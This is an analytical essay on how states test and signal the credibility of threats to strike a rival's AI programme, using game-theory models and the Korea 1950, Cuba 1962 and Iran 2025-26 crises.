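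A target wants the enforcer to see a limited probe but not a secret investment. It could be doing both, though, and the enforcer has to allow for that. With the numbers above, the enforcer does better by striking once it thinks a secret program is more than 40 percent likely. Suppose it starts at 30 percent, and thinks a state with a secret program is twice as likely to break the limit openly as a state without one. A small, open violation then raises its estimate to about 46 percent, and it strikes because of the secret program it now suspects. The target may have chosen that violation because it looked too small to fight over.

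### What simulations of AI rivalry have examined

The RAND game Breakwater comes closest to the situation discussed here. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a way to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. The game is also meant to examine how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect strategy and tolerance of risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Its list of questions does not include doubt about whether a rival would carry out a threat. Players may have felt such doubt anyway, but the game does not vary it, so the results cannot show how much it matters.

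Another set of RAND exercises shows how an enforcer might behave when it has little information. In six sessions in 2025, analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played members of the committee that advises the American president in emergencies. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, the scenario began when China brought a new AI system online and the United States started losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and the evidence suggested, but didn't prove, that Beijing was responsible.

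Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, even though they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do. This fits the idea that an enforcer may act because it is losing the ability to act later. An enforcer that had held back could therefore act without any new provocation, just because the target had repaired its networks. This evidence is limited because everyone played an American official and nobody had to decide whether to believe an American threat. The players were also responding to apparent attacks on their own country, which would push real leaders toward force even if AI were not involved.

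### What the formal models leave out

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-time prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible when the model also includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

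His additions don't include doubt about resolve. Such doubt would make no difference in his first game, because a player whose best choice is the same whatever the other side does has no reason to find out what it will do. The target has a reason to test the threat only in a different game, where it would comply with a resolute enforcer but defy a bluffer.

Other models include doubt, but about different things. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In each later period, it chooses whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret, and it can't directly observe what its rival has chosen. In the model, verification becomes less useful as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish a cheater. In a long series of small tests, the later tests would therefore come when the threat of future punishment had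 lost most of its deterrent effect, and an enforcer that still wanted to stop the program would have fewer options short of an immediate attack.

Models of this kind also reach different basic conclusions depending on their assumptions. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, whereas Root's first game makes sabotage rational. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a choice between safe development and racing. According to Tan's (2026) summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cooperation in that model can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan reaches a more pessimistic result for a race already under way. A disaster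 would hurt both states no matter which one caused it, so the harm counts equally whether a state deploys or holds back, and it drops out of the decision. Each state then deploys as if there were no danger, and even a serious accident does not slow the race.

Tan's result suggests why a threatened strike might deter a state when the risk of a shared disaster does not. The loss from a strike falls on the target, mostly because it went ahead, so it doesn't cancel out when the target compares going ahead with holding back. Tan finds something similar for legal liability, which can restrain a developer if it is large enough and falls on that developer alone. A threatened strike works like such a penalty only if the target expects it to be carried out, so doubt about the threatening state's resolve weakens the deterrent.

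### Evidence that could settle the question

A simulation could separate doubt about the enforcer's resolve from other causes of war. The organizers would secretly assign each enforcer a high or low penalty for striking, let the target choose steps of different sizes, and ask the target's players after every step how likely they thought a strike was. In half of the games, they would tell the target the enforcer's penalty. Much rarer strikes in those games would strengthen the case for taking doubt about resolve seriously, but if strikes were just as common, that doubt would not be causing them.

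The organizers could also vary whether the enforcer sees each step and whether the target knows what the enforcer has seen. A sensible target would lower its estimate less after an unanswered step if the enforcer might have missed it. If players lowered their estimates by the same amount whether or not the enforcer might have missed the step, small tests would be more dangerous than the example with two unanswered steps implies. Experienced officials would be better subjects than students, but neither group would be risking a war. The results would therefore show more about how people interpret inaction than about how much danger they would accept.

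Governments could measure part of the problem without any players. An intelligence agency could ask a laboratory in its own country to carry out a series of training runs and changes in method without telling the analysts which ones. It could then see how many the analysts detected using only the kinds of information they can get about a rival. They would probably detect a smaller share of a secretive rival's steps. So if they missed half the steps at home, no foreign government should assume that the enforcer had seen a step it did not answer.

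## Three warnings that were doubted and tested

Governments have gone ahead despite warnings in several crises unrelated to AI. For three of these, Korea in 1950, Cuba in 1962, and Iran in 2025 and 2026, there is enough evidence to ask what the threatened government believed at the time. In each case the side that had given the warning acted, and only the Cuban crisis ended without a war.

### Korea, 1950

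By late September 1950, American and allied forces had driven North Korea's army out of the South, and Washington had to decide whether to follow it across the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. On October 2, with South Korean troops already crossing, China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported a speech by Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, who said China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour".

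The next day, Zhou called in K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador, because Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that Zhou had said China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if South Koreans crossed alone. Zhou may have been less explicit. According to the summary of the Chinese record, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he said China would "take charge of the issue". Either way, he named a line that anyone could see, and the United States could heed the warning by keeping its forces south of it.

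Truman wrote in his memoirs that he had discounted the message partly because Panikkar had often played the Chinese Communists' game and so could not be treated as an impartial observer. Panikkar's deputy recalled, in Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*, that the ambassador enjoyed describing how he had hoodwinked Western diplomats. Truman also suspected that Zhou was trying to blackmail the UN General Assembly, which was about to vote on a resolution supporting operations in the North. American officials also thought China had missed its best chance to intervene, since its troops could have done far more damage in the summer, when the Americans held only a corner of the peninsula.

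These were fair reasons for doubt. China could have sent the same message through the same ambassador even if it did not intend to fight. Its troop movements were harder to fake. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a copy of an official American history, more than two-thirds of the force that later entered Korea had been in Manchuria, near the border, since July. But China might have put troops there just to guard its frontier.

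The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told General Douglas MacArthur in September that he could operate in North Korea only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had entered, announced that it would enter, or threatened to oppose him there. Zhou's message was arguably such a threat, but American troops crossed in force on October 9. Their aim was to destroy the North Korean army and unify the country, so this was a less deliberate test than a training run would be if it were meant partly to draw a response. Still, American officials knew the question was open, and Webb had asked the embassies for anything that would clarify Chinese intentions.

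China's leaders were also still debating whether to carry out their warning ten days after they gave it. On October 13, Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, reported that the Politburo had discussed the matter again and agreed to send troops, even without Soviet air support. Models of private information assume that a state knows its own resolve, but on October 3 even a spy in Mao's office could not have told Washington how the debate would end.

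Chinese divisions began crossing the Yalu River into Korea in mid-October, three days after China's foreign ministry had issued another blunt public warning. Neither MacArthur nor Washington noticed the crossing. It was the best proof that China's warnings were real, but China hid it, presumably because it now valued surprise more than deterrence.

Washington had one more chance to reconsider. Chinese troops attacked in late October, mauled an American regiment in early November, and then broke off contact for more than two weeks. MacArthur resumed his advance on November 24. The main Chinese attack began a day later and drove his forces out of North Korea.

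MacArthur had told Truman in October that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention, and that if Chinese troops tried to reach Pyongyang there would be a great slaughter. He underestimated both the chance of a response (q in the formula for the testing threshold) and the harm it would do (L), and each error made the advance look better than it was. Washington had misjudged China's strength as well as its resolve.

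A commitment problem may also have mattered. Mao's telegram argued that an enemy on the Yalu would tie down China's border army and threaten southern Manchuria's electricity supply. An American promise to stop at the river would have done little to reassure him once the troops were there. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao leaned toward intervention from August, well before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. If so, stopping there might not have kept China out. But there is little sign that Washington expected a war with China and went ahead anyway.

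Because the test failed, the United States also lost the terms it had been offered. In December, Zhou told his envoys that the 38th parallel no longer existed. The war lasted until 1953 and ended with a front line close to the parallel.

### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy's warnings about Cuba came too late to stop the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from deciding to put nuclear missiles there. Khrushchev had approved the secret deployment in the spring of 1962. In his September 4 *Statement on Cuba*, reproduced by Teaching American History, Kennedy said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles on the island, and that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were. On September 13, according to the history site Realtime1960s, he said the United States would move swiftly to defend its security, but that military action was neither required nor justified at the time.

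To comply, Khrushchev would have had to call back a large operation already under way, but he continued it. On September 11 his government announced that the arms were purely defensive. Kennedy quoted that claim in his October 22 speech, reproduced by McGraw Hill, and called it false. Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles after the American elections in November, once they were in place.

The Soviet government seems to have doubted that Kennedy would act. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko met him on October 18 and set out the Soviet position on Cuba (Gromyko, 1962, *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*). Kennedy already had photographs of the missile sites but did not mention them. The next day, Gromyko cabled Moscow that the situation was completely satisfactory and that an American attack on Cuba was almost unimaginable.

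The Americans had made a different mistake. In September their intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, because as far as they knew it had never put any outside its own territory. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that the president had drawn his line where he thought the Soviets were not and would not be. So it was easy for Kennedy to give the warning, because he did not expect to have to carry it out.

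By October, Kennedy's own warnings had made the missiles much harder for him to ignore. On the first day of the crisis, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about them. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would now increase the danger. In his televised speech, reproduced by Teaching American History, he listed his September warnings among the things the Soviet Union had defied. Khrushchev could not have known in September how resolved Kennedy would be, because some of that resolve came from the warnings themselves.

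Several things kept the crisis from becoming a war. Kennedy had almost a week to think before he had to say anything in public. He chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, over an immediate air strike. The blockade showed that he was serious and gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships around. The removal of the missiles was also easy to verify, since American planes could photograph them leaving on the decks of ships.

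In return, Khrushchev also got Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. The September warnings had included no promise against invasion. The Cubans had reason to want one, because the United States had backed a failed invasion in 1961 and was still running covert operations against Fidel Castro's government. If the Soviet Union had complied with the warnings alone, it would have left its ally exposed.

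This case fits the argument about private information best of the three. Khrushchev did not know how Kennedy would respond, and he withdrew once he found out. A defiant leader who expected an attack from the start would have had less reason to change course. There was also a commitment problem, because some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready to fire, and Cuba could not rely on American restraint without a promise.

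Both leaders reasoned better in October than in September, but they were also lucky. A Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on October 27 without Moscow's approval, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. He did not know that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Of the three cases, Iran's is the closest to a threatened strike on an AI program, because the United States and Israel threatened to bomb a technical program that could make a rival more powerful. Iran's expectations changed between one threat and the next, so whether it doubted the threats depends on the date.

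In March 2025, Donald Trump offered talks in a letter to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Dawn's *Iran supreme leader Khamenei rebuffs Trump threat over nuclear deal* (2025), Trump gave Iran two months to decide and threatened to bomb it if it did not accept. Khamenei said on March 31 that Iran did not think an attack was "very probable". This is weak evidence that he doubted the threat, because a leader in his position has good reason to sound calm whatever he believes.

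Iran joined the talks but would not give up enriching uranium. In June it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the agency was due to visit on June 13, the day Israel attacked. There is no evidence that Iran declared the site to test how anyone would respond, though it could look that way. Israel had prepared its attack long before the declaration.

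Better evidence about what Iran's leaders expected comes from a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted as *A Miscalculation by Iran Led to Israeli Strikes' Extensive Toll, Officials Say*. Its reporters interviewed half a dozen senior Iranian officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guard, all unnamed. Iran's leaders had spent more than a week planning for an Israeli attack in case the talks failed. But they did not expect one before the next round, set for June 15 in Oman, and they dismissed reports of an imminent attack as propaganda meant to win concessions. On the night of the attack, senior commanders stayed in their own homes instead of going to safe houses. The head of the Guard's aerospace unit defied a directive by gathering with his staff at one base, where Israel killed them.

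So these officials took the threat seriously, but they were wrong about when Israel would carry it out, and possibly about who had to agree first. The law and policy site Just Security argues that Iran underestimated the chance of such a large attack without American involvement, although Israeli officials had signaled for months that they were ready. Porter (2025) reported in *'We were negotiating'* that there had also been some cautious optimism in Tehran about reaching a deal.

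The talks made the threat harder to judge. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the former American diplomat Aaron David Miller says Trump must have known the next round would not take place but kept pretending it would, which left Iran's leaders off guard. An enforcer could likewise keep negotiating with a rival over its AI program while preparing an air strike.

The United States joined the attack and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, shortly before the fighting stopped. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. By January 2026, Iran was trying to rebuild its facilities even deeper underground, according to someone familiar with American intelligence quoted by the Greek site Sofokleous10.

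That month Trump made a new threat, this time over the killing of protesters. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv, he told Iranians that help was on its way, then said the killings had stopped and put off military action. Iran could have concluded that he was bluffing. Saudi Arabia's defense minister told a private briefing in Washington that Iran's government would come out stronger if Trump did not follow through, according to an Axios report relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr.

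The signals soon became much more expensive. By mid-February, the United States had a carrier group near Iran, was sending a second carrier with thousands more troops, and was preparing for weeks of operations, according to Reuters reporting carried by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *US military preparing for potentially weeks-long Iran operations* (2026).

Iran seems to have believed these signals. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes*, wrote on February 20 that Iranian officials and analysts expected a short, heavy campaign to cripple the country's missile forces, though at least one establishment analyst still thought Trump wanted only a low-risk show of force. But the leadership saw giving in under pressure as a threat to its survival. Vatanka thought it might accept large strikes rather than make concessions it had long rejected,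 as long as the strikes did not aim to bring down the government. Iran's leaders also believed their missiles had forced Israel to stop in June, which made another round of fighting look survivable.

A government that thinks this way is mostly defying the threat, not testing it.

The United States and Israel attacked on February 28 and killed Khamenei that day. Arab Center Washington DC's *After Khamenei* reports that he had apparently refused to move to a bunker, and argues that he expected to die. If Tehran misjudged something by then, it was probably how far the attack would go. It is also hard to say which threat the attack enforced, because Trump and his officials gave different justifications for it (Fortune, 2026).

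Washington also tested a threat, Khamenei's February 1 warning that an attack would start a regional war. According to Mint's *Iran's Top Leader Warns of Regional War as Trump Renews Demands*, Trump replied that without a deal, "we'll find out whether or not he was right". Iran then struck targets around the Gulf, including the Amazon data centers, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Vice President JD Vance later blamed the war for his party's losses in the midterm elections, but Trump said he would do it again.

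The fighting has not produced a lasting settlement. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes an April ceasefire and a June memorandum that collapsed over the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement. In Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, he asks what an agreement would be worth if war started again two months later. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, so each side wants a promise that the other may be unable to make believable.

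Months of war showed each side what the other would do, which should have made a deal easier if doubt about resolve had been the main obstacle. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that by September, new American assessments suggested Tehran thought it better understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure. In October, The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran tense as Iranian leaders expect renewed US strikes* reported that Iran's leaders considered new strikes inevitable. The continuing deadlock points to a commitment problem, though the two sides also disagree about the strait, sanctions and frozen money.

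Iran may test American warnings again. In November, JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026) covered reports that Iran was preparing to challenge the American naval blockade. Trump said he hoped it would. The IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is believed to store its enriched uranium. The attacks had not removed the material, and with inspectors shut out, the agency knew less about it than before.

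### Why believed threats are missing from the record

Each of these cases is included because a government tested a threat, so they cannot show how often threats work. If a government believes a warning and stays on its side of the line, there may be no crisis for historians to study. The cases also do not establish that tested threats usually turn out to be real or that two tests in three end in war.

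Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) explains how this can mislead researchers. It begins with a dispute over threats made to protect another country. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that the threats worked in 34 of 58 such crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same data and accepted only 10 cases, at most two of them successes. They left out many cases because they found too little evidence that one side or the other seriously meant to fight.

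Threats do worse in the cases where both sides were serious, which seems odd. Fearon's explanation is that governments choose whether to enter a crisis. Leaders who start one and then back down suffer politically at home, so a government with only a mild interest in what is at stake will not start one if it expects resistance. A government that starts one anyway probably cares a great deal, and a late warning is unlikely to stop it. When resistance looks unlikely, governments with only a mild interest start crises too, and they tend to back down at the first serious warning.

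Suppose 100 governments are considering a challenge, of which 80 are opportunists and 20 are determined. If they doubt the threat, all 100 go ahead. A late warning then stops all the opportunists and two of the determined governments. If they believe the threat from the start, the opportunists and half of the determined governments stay out. The other ten go ahead, and a late warning stops one.

| | Threat doubted at first | Threat believed at first |
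|---|---|---|
| Governments that start a challenge | 100 | 10 |
| Stopped by a late warning | 82 | 1 |
| Carry on regardless | 18 | 9 |
| Late warnings that succeed | 82% | 10% |

The believed threat works better, since only nine governments carry on instead of 18. But a historian who studied only the crises would see late warnings fail nine times in ten and might conclude that believable threats don't work. Fearon stresses that credibility does not cause these failures. In any single crisis, a more believable warning should still help.

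He illustrates the point with two German decisions. In 1903, German diplomats expected little American resistance when they sent gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have fought. In 1914, the German chancellor seems to have thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia. Russia's military preparations convinced him that it would, but he had already accepted that risk and went ahead.

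Cuba and Iran fit this pattern. Khrushchev expected to get away with putting missiles in Cuba, and he backed down when he met resistance. Iran's leaders expected to be bombed in February 2026, and a second aircraft carrier did not change their position. Korea is harder to classify. Washington thought Chinese intervention unlikely, so an unmistakable Chinese signal before October 9 might have stopped Washington, but nobody can know whether it would have, because China kept its best signal hidden.

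Another explanation, from Lebow and Stein, is that leaders who badly want something become biased and ignore warnings. This could also describe Washington in the autumn of 1950, when victory seemed weeks away. If selection explains the record, an enforcer should make its threat believable before the target commits itself, but if bias explains it, even an early and believable warning may fail.

The choice of cases is a second problem, because in all three the state that gave the warning eventually acted. None shows what happens when a warning is a bluff. In 2012, Barack Obama warned Syria's government that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. It used them on a large scale in August 2013, and the United States did not bomb it, though Syria did agree to give up its declared stockpile. Cases like that one would make testing a threat look much safer.

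Even the outcomes are hard to classify. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which compiles crises from 1895 to 1985, adds a category for compromise between success and failure. The Cuban settlement fits that category, since Khrushchev removed his missiles and Kennedy made concessions in return.

### Where an AI program would differ

American troops crossing the 38th parallel were easy to see, and aerial photographs were enough to identify missile sites in Cuba. Iran's program was harder to follow, but inspectors could at least weigh uranium while they had access. No comparable measurement shows how close an AI laboratory is to superintelligence, so an enforcer could have less time to respond than Kennedy had.

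China had no nuclear weapons in 1950, and Iran had none when Israel and the United States attacked it, so their opponents could escalate with much less fear of nuclear retaliation from the country they were fighting. An American strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be closer to the Cuban missile crisis, when each government could destroy the other's cities. That danger made Kennedy look for something short of an air strike, and he chose a blockade, which could stop more missiles from arriving. An enforcer could similarly cut off the supply of new chips, but that would not stop a training run on chips the target already had.

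## When a costly signal separates a real threat from a bluff

Truman could discount Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950 partly because a bluffing government could have sent the same message. An enforcer that intends to carry out its threat therefore needs a costly signal, one that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources up front that they can't recover, as when they mobilize troops. They tie their hands when they make backing down later more damaging to themselves, for example by issuing a threat so publicly that voters would punish them for dropping it. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

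Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal. If they send one and the other side goes ahead anyway, they fight. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. He measured that risk from before the crisis, when nobody yet knows how resolved the leader will be.

### When spending money shows resolve

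Suppose a strike would cost the enforcer 5 and would fully protect its stake, meaning whatever it would lose if the target's program went ahead. The stake is 10 for a resolute enforcer and 3 for a bluffer, and the target doesn't know which it faces. (The numbers in this example and its variations are only illustrations.)

If the target goes ahead, the resolute enforcer strikes and is left with 10 − 5, or 5. The bluffer does nothing and is left with zero, because a strike would cost 5 and protect only 3. If the target believes the threat and stops, either enforcer keeps its whole stake. Convincing the target is therefore worth 5 to the resolute enforcer and 3 to the bluffer, so a signal that costs 4 separates them. The resolute enforcer sends it and ends up with 6 instead of 5, while a bluffer that sent it would end up with −1 instead of zero.

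A signal that cost 2 would show nothing, because the bluffer would pay for it too, and even the resolute enforcer would not send one that cost 6. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, explains that only one size of signal appears in Fearon's model because the target wants to know whether the enforcer would fight, not exactly how much it cares. The enforcer has to spend enough to remove that doubt, and anything beyond that is wasted money.

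Now suppose the target knows the stake is 10 but not what a strike would cost the enforcer. A strike would cost a resolute enforcer 4 and a bluffer 16.

| What the target doubts | Enforcer | Stake | Cost of a strike | Result if the target goes ahead | Value of convincing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stake | Resolute | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The stake | Bluffer | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| The cost of a strike | Resolute | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
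| The cost of a strike | Bluffer | 10 | 16 | 0 | 10 |

When the doubt is about the cost of a strike, the resolute enforcer would accept a sunk cost of at most 4 to convince the target, while the bluffer would accept up to 10. The bluffer would therefore match any sunk cost that the resolute enforcer would accept.

Changing the numbers would not help. If two enforcers have the same stake and the target doubts their threats, the resolute one can still get something by striking, but the bluffer gets nothing. The bluffer therefore always gains more from convincing the target, even if a strike would protect only part of the stake.

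When enforcers differ in both stake and strike cost, spending can separate a resolute enforcer from a bluffer only if a strike would cost the resolute enforcer more than the bluffer's whole stake. A resolute enforcer with a stake of 10 and a strike cost of 4 could prove itself against a bluffer with a stake of 3 by paying 3.5. If new weapons cut its strike cost to 2, it would be more willing to strike but could no longer prove this by spending, because striking would cost it less than outspending the bluffer.

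Fearon's bargaining model measured resolve by the cost of war relative to the enforcer's stake. By that measure the two examples are nearly the same. A strike costs the resolute enforcer 0.5 of its stake in one and 0.4 in the other, and the bluffer about 1.7 and 1.6 times its stake. A test would also turn out the same way in both. But an enforcer can signal resolve by sinking costs only when the target is unsure of the enforcer's stake, as Fearon's 1997 model assumes.

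A target may doubt a threat to its AI program for either of two reasons. It may question whether the enforcer's leaders really expect superintelligence to bring dominance, as Mueller's account of leaders' beliefs suggests. Heavy spending by the enforcer could help to resolve this doubt about how much its leaders think is at stake. Or the target may be unsure how much those leaders fear nuclear retaliation, which is closer to what Wildeford and Delaney emphasize. Spending is poor evidence on that question, because leaders who were terrified of retaliation would spend heavily to avoid having to choose between a strike and a retreat.

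### What tying hands changes

Suppose the leaders of the bluffer with a stake of 10 and a strike cost of 16 have promised so publicly to strike that they would lose another 8 by backing down. If the target goes ahead, backing down means a total loss of 18, the stake plus the penalty. That is more than the strike cost of 16, so the former bluffer strikes.

Both enforcers could make the promise, so the target still doesn't know which one it faces. It no longer needs to know, because either one would strike. The promise harms the enforcer only if the target goes ahead. The enforcer then launches a strike it would have avoided by keeping quiet, and a war may follow.

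A target might go ahead because it is defiant, because a company crossed the line without permission, or because its leaders didn't realize how far the enforcer had committed itself. In the earlier example, a strike costs 5 and the target doubts the stake. The target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enforcer is resolute, which is below its testing threshold of 25 percent, so without a costly signal it goes ahead. There is also a 10 percent chance that the target is defiant and will go ahead regardless. The enforcer can sink 4, or it can accept a penalty of 3 for backing down, which is enough to make a bluffer strike.

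| | No costly signal | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Resolute enforcer's average result | 5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Bluffer's average result | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average for both kinds of enforcer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

This reproduces both parts of Fearon's comparison. Tying hands gives the enforcer by far the best average result, because the enforcer usually loses nothing by it and even a bluffer can use it. But it makes a strike five times as likely as sinking costs does, because an enforcer that would otherwise have been bluffing must now strike any defiant target. If 30 percent of targets were defiant, tying hands would lead to a strike 30 percent of the time, which is worse than sending no signal.

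Timing adds to the danger. Kennedy's September warnings over Cuba tied his hands but came too late to prevent the deployment they were about.

Some scholars also doubt that leaders can create large enough penalties. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that political scientists have had limited success in explaining where audience costs come from. He finds it "heroic" to assume that damage to something as vague as national honor could make peace worse than war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for audience costs in a dozen great-power crises and reported little evidence that they played a crucial role in any of them, in a passage quoted by Quek (2020) in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

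The assumption is even harder to accept between nuclear powers. If a strike would lead to a war in which the enforcer would lose 1,000, an enforcer with a stake of 10 would prefer to strike only if the penalty for backing down exceeded 990, which is worse than any election defeat.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, suggested a way around this problem that he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Leaders who would never choose a nuclear war can still take a step that might escalate into one. If the war would be a loss of 1,000, a step with a 0.5 percent chance of causing it has an average loss of 5, so an enforcer with a stake of 10 might take it. Slantchev cites the Soviet fighters that flew dangerously close to Western transport planes during the Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949. After one such encounter, a British plane crashed, killing everyone on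 board. The British then sent armed escorts, and the Soviets stopped. The Soviets had shown some resolve by creating a risk of war, but they did not make the other side give way.

### Preparations that make fighting more attractive

Real military preparations rarely fit either of Fearon's categories. Mobilizing troops costs a state money whether or not it fights, but it also improves the state's chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev modeled preparations that have both effects.

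In the model, one state holds a territory that another may want. The holder first decides how much to spend on defending it. The challenger, which alone knows how much it values the territory, then either does nothing or pays for forces of its own. If the challenger mobilizes, the holder can give in or resist, and if the holder resists, the challenger can back down or attack. The side with more forces is more likely to win. In a dispute over AI, the holder would be the target, which can disperse and harden its program, and the challenger would be the enforcer.

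In one of Slantchev's two examples, a war would cost the challenger 0.35, apart from what it spends on forces, on a scale where its highest possible valuation of the territory is 1. Knowing that the challenger is reluctant to fight, the holder spends only 0.07 on defense. A challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more then spends 0.33 on forces, and the holder gives in. There is never a war, but the challengers that value the territory at less than about 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the holder resisted. The chance that the challenger would fight is 58 percent before it mobilizes and 87 percent afterwards, so the holder isn't willing to call a possible bluff.

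In Fearon's result, leaders never bluff. In Slantchev's example, preparation screens out challengers that care little about what is at stake, but some bluffers remain, and the holder gives in even though it knows the challenger may be bluffing.

In the other example, war would cost the challenger only 0.01. The holder now spends 0.25 on defense, so a challenger would need forces worth 0.50 to make it give in. Challengers that value the territory at less than 0.36 stay away, and those that value it at 0.55 or more spend the 0.50 and get it without a fight. Those in between buy a smaller force and go to war. The chance of war is 19 percent at the start and 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized.

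Slantchev's formulas show why the middle group fights. A challenger that values the territory at 0.45 would lose 0.05 by spending 0.50 to get it peacefully. If it instead spends about 0.08 on forces and attacks, it has only a one-in-four chance of winning but gains about 0.02 on average.

The holder in this example can tell from the size of the force that the challenger will fight. The signal has separated a real threat from a bluff, but war follows anyway because the holder would rather fight such a small force than give in. "A credible threat to fight cannot buy peace by itself," Slantchev writes. The threat also has to make fighting worse for the other side than giving in.

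A target should therefore read a very large deployment as a possible attempt to win without fighting, and a modest one as a possible sign that the enforcer has decided a limited strike is easier than intimidation. As a side effect, hardening the AI program makes intimidation more difficult and could lead some enforcers to strike rather than threaten. The idea that a very large deployment may be an attempt to avoid fighting doesn't fit Iran's case well, since Iran held out against the large American deployment of early 2026 and the attack followed.

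Preparation can also turn an empty threat into a real one. Slantchev considers a case in which the holder of a territory knows that the challenger values it at 0.5. The holder would at first rather give up the territory than fight for it, but it spends 0.37 on defense anyway. Giving up would now leave it with −0.37 and fighting with about −0.05, because its forces make victory much more likely. The holder would therefore fight, so the challenger stays away. An enforcer that had paid to put forces within range of a rival's data centers could likewise come to prefer striking to backing down.

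Slantchev's model applies only partly to nuclear powers. More forces could improve the enforcer's chance of destroying a data center, but they would not protect its cities from retaliation. If the enforcer hesitates because it fears retaliation, preparing for the strike does little to make it more willing to attack, and a target that knows this should not treat the preparations as strong evidence that an attack will come.

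### Alliances and nuclear weapons abroad

Fuhrmann and Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) is the historical study that most directly compares the two kinds of signal. They asked whether a nuclear-armed state can deter attacks on an ally by announcing that it will defend the ally, or whether it must also put nuclear weapons on the ally's soil. They treated a formal alliance as tying hands, because a state that abandons an ally suffers for it later, and a nuclear deployment as sinking costs. Their new dataset covered nuclear deployments in foreign countries from 1950 to 2000.

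Fuhrmann and Sechser found that formal alliances with nuclear states had a significant deterrent effect, but that stationing nuclear weapons in the ally's country added little. They summarized their findings in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014).

One possible explanation for the finding is that the doubt was about how much a country would suffer by carrying out its threat. In the Cold War, Soviet leaders had little reason to doubt that Washington valued Western Europe, but more reason to doubt that it would risk American cities to defend it. In the example with equal stakes, spending can't resolve that kind of doubt, but a binding promise can. The study did not test this explanation.

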